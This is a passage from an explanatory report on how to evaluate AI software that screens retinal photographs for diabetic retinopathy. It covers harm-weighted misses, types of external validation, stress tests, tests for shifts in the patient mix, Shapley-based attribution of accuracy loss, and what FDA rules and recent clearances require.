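System A has the higher sensitivity, at 92.2% against 88.4%. But its misses cause 48 + 108 + 180 = 336 units of harm, more than twice the 112 + 18 + 15 = 145 units from system B's misses. A buyer who compared only overall sensitivity would choose system A.

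The weights of 6 and 30 are debatable, but system A would still do more harm than system B if severe and proliferative disease shared any weight above about 3.1. Someone who thinks a year's delay is at least four times as bad in advanced disease as in moderate disease can therefore prefer system B without settling on exact weights.

The delay is the hardest part to estimate. A miss caused by the clinic's camera may well recur at the next screening, because the camera and the network will be the same, while a miss caused by a badly timed blink probably won't. Evaluators should therefore assign longer delays to systematic errors than to random ones. The stages with the fewest cases also have the heaviest weights. In this example, one more missed proliferative case would add 15 units to system B's total, so evaluators should report the raw number of misses at each stage, with upper bounds, next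 to the weighted score.

### Four kinds of external validation

External validation can change the date, the place, the camera or the patients. These tests answer different questions.

| Type | What changes | What it measures well | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Later patients at the same clinics | Effects of software updates, new staff and ageing equipment | Reliance on a cue that those clinics have always had |
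| Geographic | Hospital, region or country | The combined effect of a new setting | Which difference caused the loss |
| Device | Camera, ideally with the same patients | The effect of the camera | Eyes that only one camera can photograph, if unreadable pairs are dropped |
| Population | Age, ethnicity or type of diabetes, at the same clinics | Differences between groups of patients | Differences in disease severity or image quality between the groups |

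Temporal validation is the easiest kind to arrange but usually the weakest test, because a shortcut that works this year will probably still work next year. Geographic validation is a much harder test, but bad results are hard to explain, as the collapses in performance on outside datasets described earlier show.

Device validation gives the clearest results when researchers photograph the same patients with each device. In the EyeArt study, researchers photographed participants with both Canon and Topcon cameras at six sites that had supplied no training data. Sensitivity for referable DR was almost the same, at 95.9% with the Canon and 94.4% with the Topcon, but the false alarm rate was 13.6% with the Canon and 8.9% with the Topcon. The confidence intervals overlap, but a difference of that size would matter to a clinic planning its specialist appointments.

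A developer with a limited budget should choose tests based on the planned use. A product for one national programme with a single approved camera needs temporal and population tests most. A product for sale worldwide needs all four types of test, and good results in one country don't reduce the need for device tests in another.

### Stress tests

A stress test applies a controlled change to photographs with known grades and increases it in steps. It shows how much change a system can tolerate and what kind of errors it makes beyond that point, but it can't replace testing on photographs from a real camera.

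Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, tested two CNNs (DenseNet-121 and ResNet-34) and two transformers (ViT and Swin) on chest X-rays and skin photographs. They changed blur, brightness, contrast, sharpness and gamma (which lightens or darkens the middle tones) at six levels of severity. AUC stayed steady in most tests, but at a fixed threshold the shares of diseased and healthy patients flagged often rose or fell together, especially with the CNNs. Compression had a similar effect on retinal photographs in Singapore, where AUC fell only slightly but false alarms more than tripled.

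The transformers were generally more stable than the CNNs, but ViT was much less stable when Islam and colleagues trained it without pretraining on everyday photographs. The result is therefore weak evidence that transformers are inherently safer. Training on altered images also improved stability, mainly against the same alterations, so a stress test should include some alterations that the developer didn't use in training.

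For DR, a developer could test blur, colour and exposure as follows:

1. Measure how much each property varies across the cameras and clinics on the list, and set the steps to cover that range and somewhat beyond it.
2. Apply each change separately, then in likely combinations, such as a dark picture with a yellow tint.
3. Include uneven exposure as well as changes to the whole picture.
4. Keep the threshold and the quality check fixed, and record refusals, false alarms and misses by disease stage at every step.

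Recording refusals matters because intermediate levels of damage are often the most dangerous. The invented results below are for 100 diseased eyes.

| Blur | Refused | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 90 | 8 |
| Slight | 3 | 87 | 10 |
| Moderate | 6 | 76 | 18 |
| Strong | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Extreme | 90 | 4 | 6 |

Extreme blur causes few misses because the quality check rejects nearly all such pictures. Strong blur causes the most misses because it hides the lesions, yet the pictures usually pass the check. Making the check stricter would fix this fault without changing the network.

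A system can pass every stress test and still fail on a real camera, which may change sharpness, colour and reflections in a combination nobody simulated. Failing a stress test is more informative than passing one. If moderate blur doubles the miss rate and a clinic's photographs are often that blurred, the system isn't ready for that clinic.

### Detecting a changed patient mix

A developer may validate a system on a varied population and then sell it to a clinic whose patients mostly belong to one part of that population. Detectors of unfamiliar images won't flag this shift, because only the proportions have changed and each photograph still resembles some photograph in the validation set.

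A statistical test can compare the two sets as a whole. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) studied this with 130,576 gradable EyePACS photographs in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*. Their most successful test trains a second CNN, a ResNet-50, to predict whether a photograph comes from the validation set or the new clinic, then compares its average score on unused photographs from each set. To estimate how large a difference could arise by chance, the test shuffles the photographs between the sets many times and repeats the comparison. The test needs no DR grades from the new clinic, so the clinic could run it during a trial period before acting on any screening results.

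The next table shows how often this test detected each of four changes at a false alarm rate of 5%. The columns give the number of photographs compared from each set.

| New clinic's patients | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only photographs of merely adequate quality | 16% | 73% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Only patients with other conditions such as cataract or glaucoma | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
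| Only one ethnic group, averaged over groups | 79% | 91% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| Only women | 7% | 28% | 58% | 78% | 98% |

The last value for ethnicity comes from the same run of tests, which detected every such change in samples of 200 photographs. These results are encouraging because a small screening service takes about a hundred photographs a week. But the second network also needs training photographs from both sets. With 1% of the original training images, it detected the change in quality 72% of the time in samples of 100.

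The changes were also extreme, since every patient in the new clinic belonged to one group. Koch and colleagues tried weaker changes too, and reliably detected one that made adequate photographs five times as likely to be drawn. Even that is a large change, since it would raise the share of adequate photographs from about 40% to 77%.

A simpler test compares the DR classifier's outputs at the two places and needs no training on the new clinic's photographs. It detected the patients with other conditions well but did not detect the change in the patients' sex distribution at all.

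Detecting a change doesn't show that it is harmful. The DR classifier in this study, also a ResNet-50, graded 86.8% of all test photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 84.5% on the adequate photographs, 84.3% on patients with other conditions and 81.0% on Indian patients. It was 87.9% on women, so the test could raise an alarm at a clinic with only female patients even though accuracy there would be slightly higher. At a 5% false alarm rate, a clinic that ran the test every week would get two or three false alarms a year. A sensible response to an alarm is to have experts grade a sample of the new photographs and measure the classifier's accuracy directly.

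Nor can any comparison of ungraded photographs detect a change in grading standards, which leaves the pictures as they were.

### Attributing a loss of accuracy

When accuracy falls, the developer needs to know how much of the loss comes from each change. This is hard to work out because one change can worsen the effect of another. Suppose a system's sensitivity is 90% at its original site, 80% with a new camera alone, 86% with a new patient mix alone and 70% with both. Changing the camera lowers sensitivity by 10 points if it happens first, but by 16 points if it happens after the patient mix changes.

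*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides such a loss using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could be introduced. In this example, the camera accounts for (10 + 16)/2 = 13 points and the patient mix for (4 + 10)/2 = 7, which add up to the full loss of 20.

Usually nobody has measured performance in the intermediate cases, such as the new camera with the old patients, so the method estimates it by giving more weight to the home cases that resemble those at the new site. In one test, Zhang and colleagues deliberately removed many older patients from a set of intensive care data from the American Midwest. They trained a model based on decision trees on the remaining data to predict deaths, then applied it to the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the drop in performance to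 age, and adding older patients to the training data reduced the drop by 36.6%.

Two assumptions make this hard to apply to fundus photographs. The user must know which variables influence which others, because the same loss can have different explanations under different causal assumptions. The home data must also contain examples of everything found at the new site. Reweighting can approximate an older population if the home clinic has some older patients, but not a camera the clinic never used. For a new camera, photographing some of the same patients with both cameras is simpler and much more convincing.

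### What US regulators require

The FDA's rule for retinal diagnostic software, section 886.1100 of the federal regulations, requires clinical tests under the expected conditions of use but sets no minimum sensitivity (eCFR, *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, 2026). The table compares the rule with the measurements described above.

| Measurement | Does the rule require it? |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values | Yes, for each result the product reports |
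| Confidence intervals | Yes |
| Allowance for several samples from one patient | Yes, unless the company can justify treating them as independent |
| Variation between operators and cameras | Yes |
| Effect of camera characteristics | The company must describe the expected effect and set minimum specifications |
| Refusals and a worst-case analysis | Not by name, though tests must cover the range of possible outputs |
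| Results for the worst patient group | No, only a description of the population tested |
| A bound on missed proliferative disease | No, unless the product reports it as a separate result |
| Misses weighted by harm | No |
| Graded stress tests | No |
| Tests for a changed patient mix, or attribution of a loss | No |

Reviewers can still ask for more in a particular case, and companies sometimes volunteer it, as Eyenuk did with its worst-case figures.

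The clearance of iPredict-DR shows what evidence is enough for the FDA. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the agency cleared the software on 2 July 2026 as substantially equivalent to IDx-DR, which was already on the market. A copy of the FDA's summary published by Innolitics reports results for 871 patients, all photographed with one camera model, the iCare DRSPlus. The software correctly classified 184 of 215 positive patients (85.6%) and 602 of 656 negative patients (91.8%).

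The positive group also includes patients whose reference photographs were too poor to grade, unless the software rejected them too. As in the study of veterans' photographs, the reported sensitivity is therefore not for disease alone. The published result doesn't break down the 31 missed patients by stage, so all of them could have had moderate disease, or several could have had proliferative DR. The trial had 192 Black and 72 Asian participants, but the summary reports only an overall sensitivity.

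To measure variation between users and devices, the company tested 50 people with three operators and two units of the same camera model. Results from different operators agreed 91% of the time, against a target of 80%. This is useful evidence about repeat photographs, but not about the effect of using another camera model.

#### Changing the camera or the algorithm

The rule requires each company to have a protocol stating what level of technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For EyeArt, adding the Topcon NW400 camera meant a new clinical study and a new submission, which also covered an updated quality check. Eyenuk also ran the new version on data from 655 participants in its original trial to check that the results hadn't worsened. AEYE Health's AEYE-DS already worked with a desktop camera. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable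 diabetic retinopathy screening*, its clearance for use with a handheld camera relied on two prospective studies, with sensitivities of 92% to 93%.

A company can now ask the FDA to approve some changes in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024; reissued as FDA, 2025) recommends that the company submit a plan describing the changes, how it will test them and their likely risks. If the FDA authorises the plan and the company follows it, the company can make each planned change without a new submission. If it makes a planned change but departs from the agreed tests, it will probably need a new submission. The guidance, which is not binding, recommends that a plan include only a small number of specific changes that the company can verify.

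A plan could name a second camera, the number of patients to photograph on both devices and the lowest acceptable sensitivity in each group, but it couldn't reasonably cover every camera a clinic might buy. The FDA authorised no such plan for AEYE-DS (FDA, 2022) or EyeArt 2.2.0 (FDA, 2023), though both decisions came before the final guidance.

Evidence gathered before a device is sold remains important because monitoring after sale is weak. In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt some radiology software from premarket review, partly because of the limits of monitoring after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.
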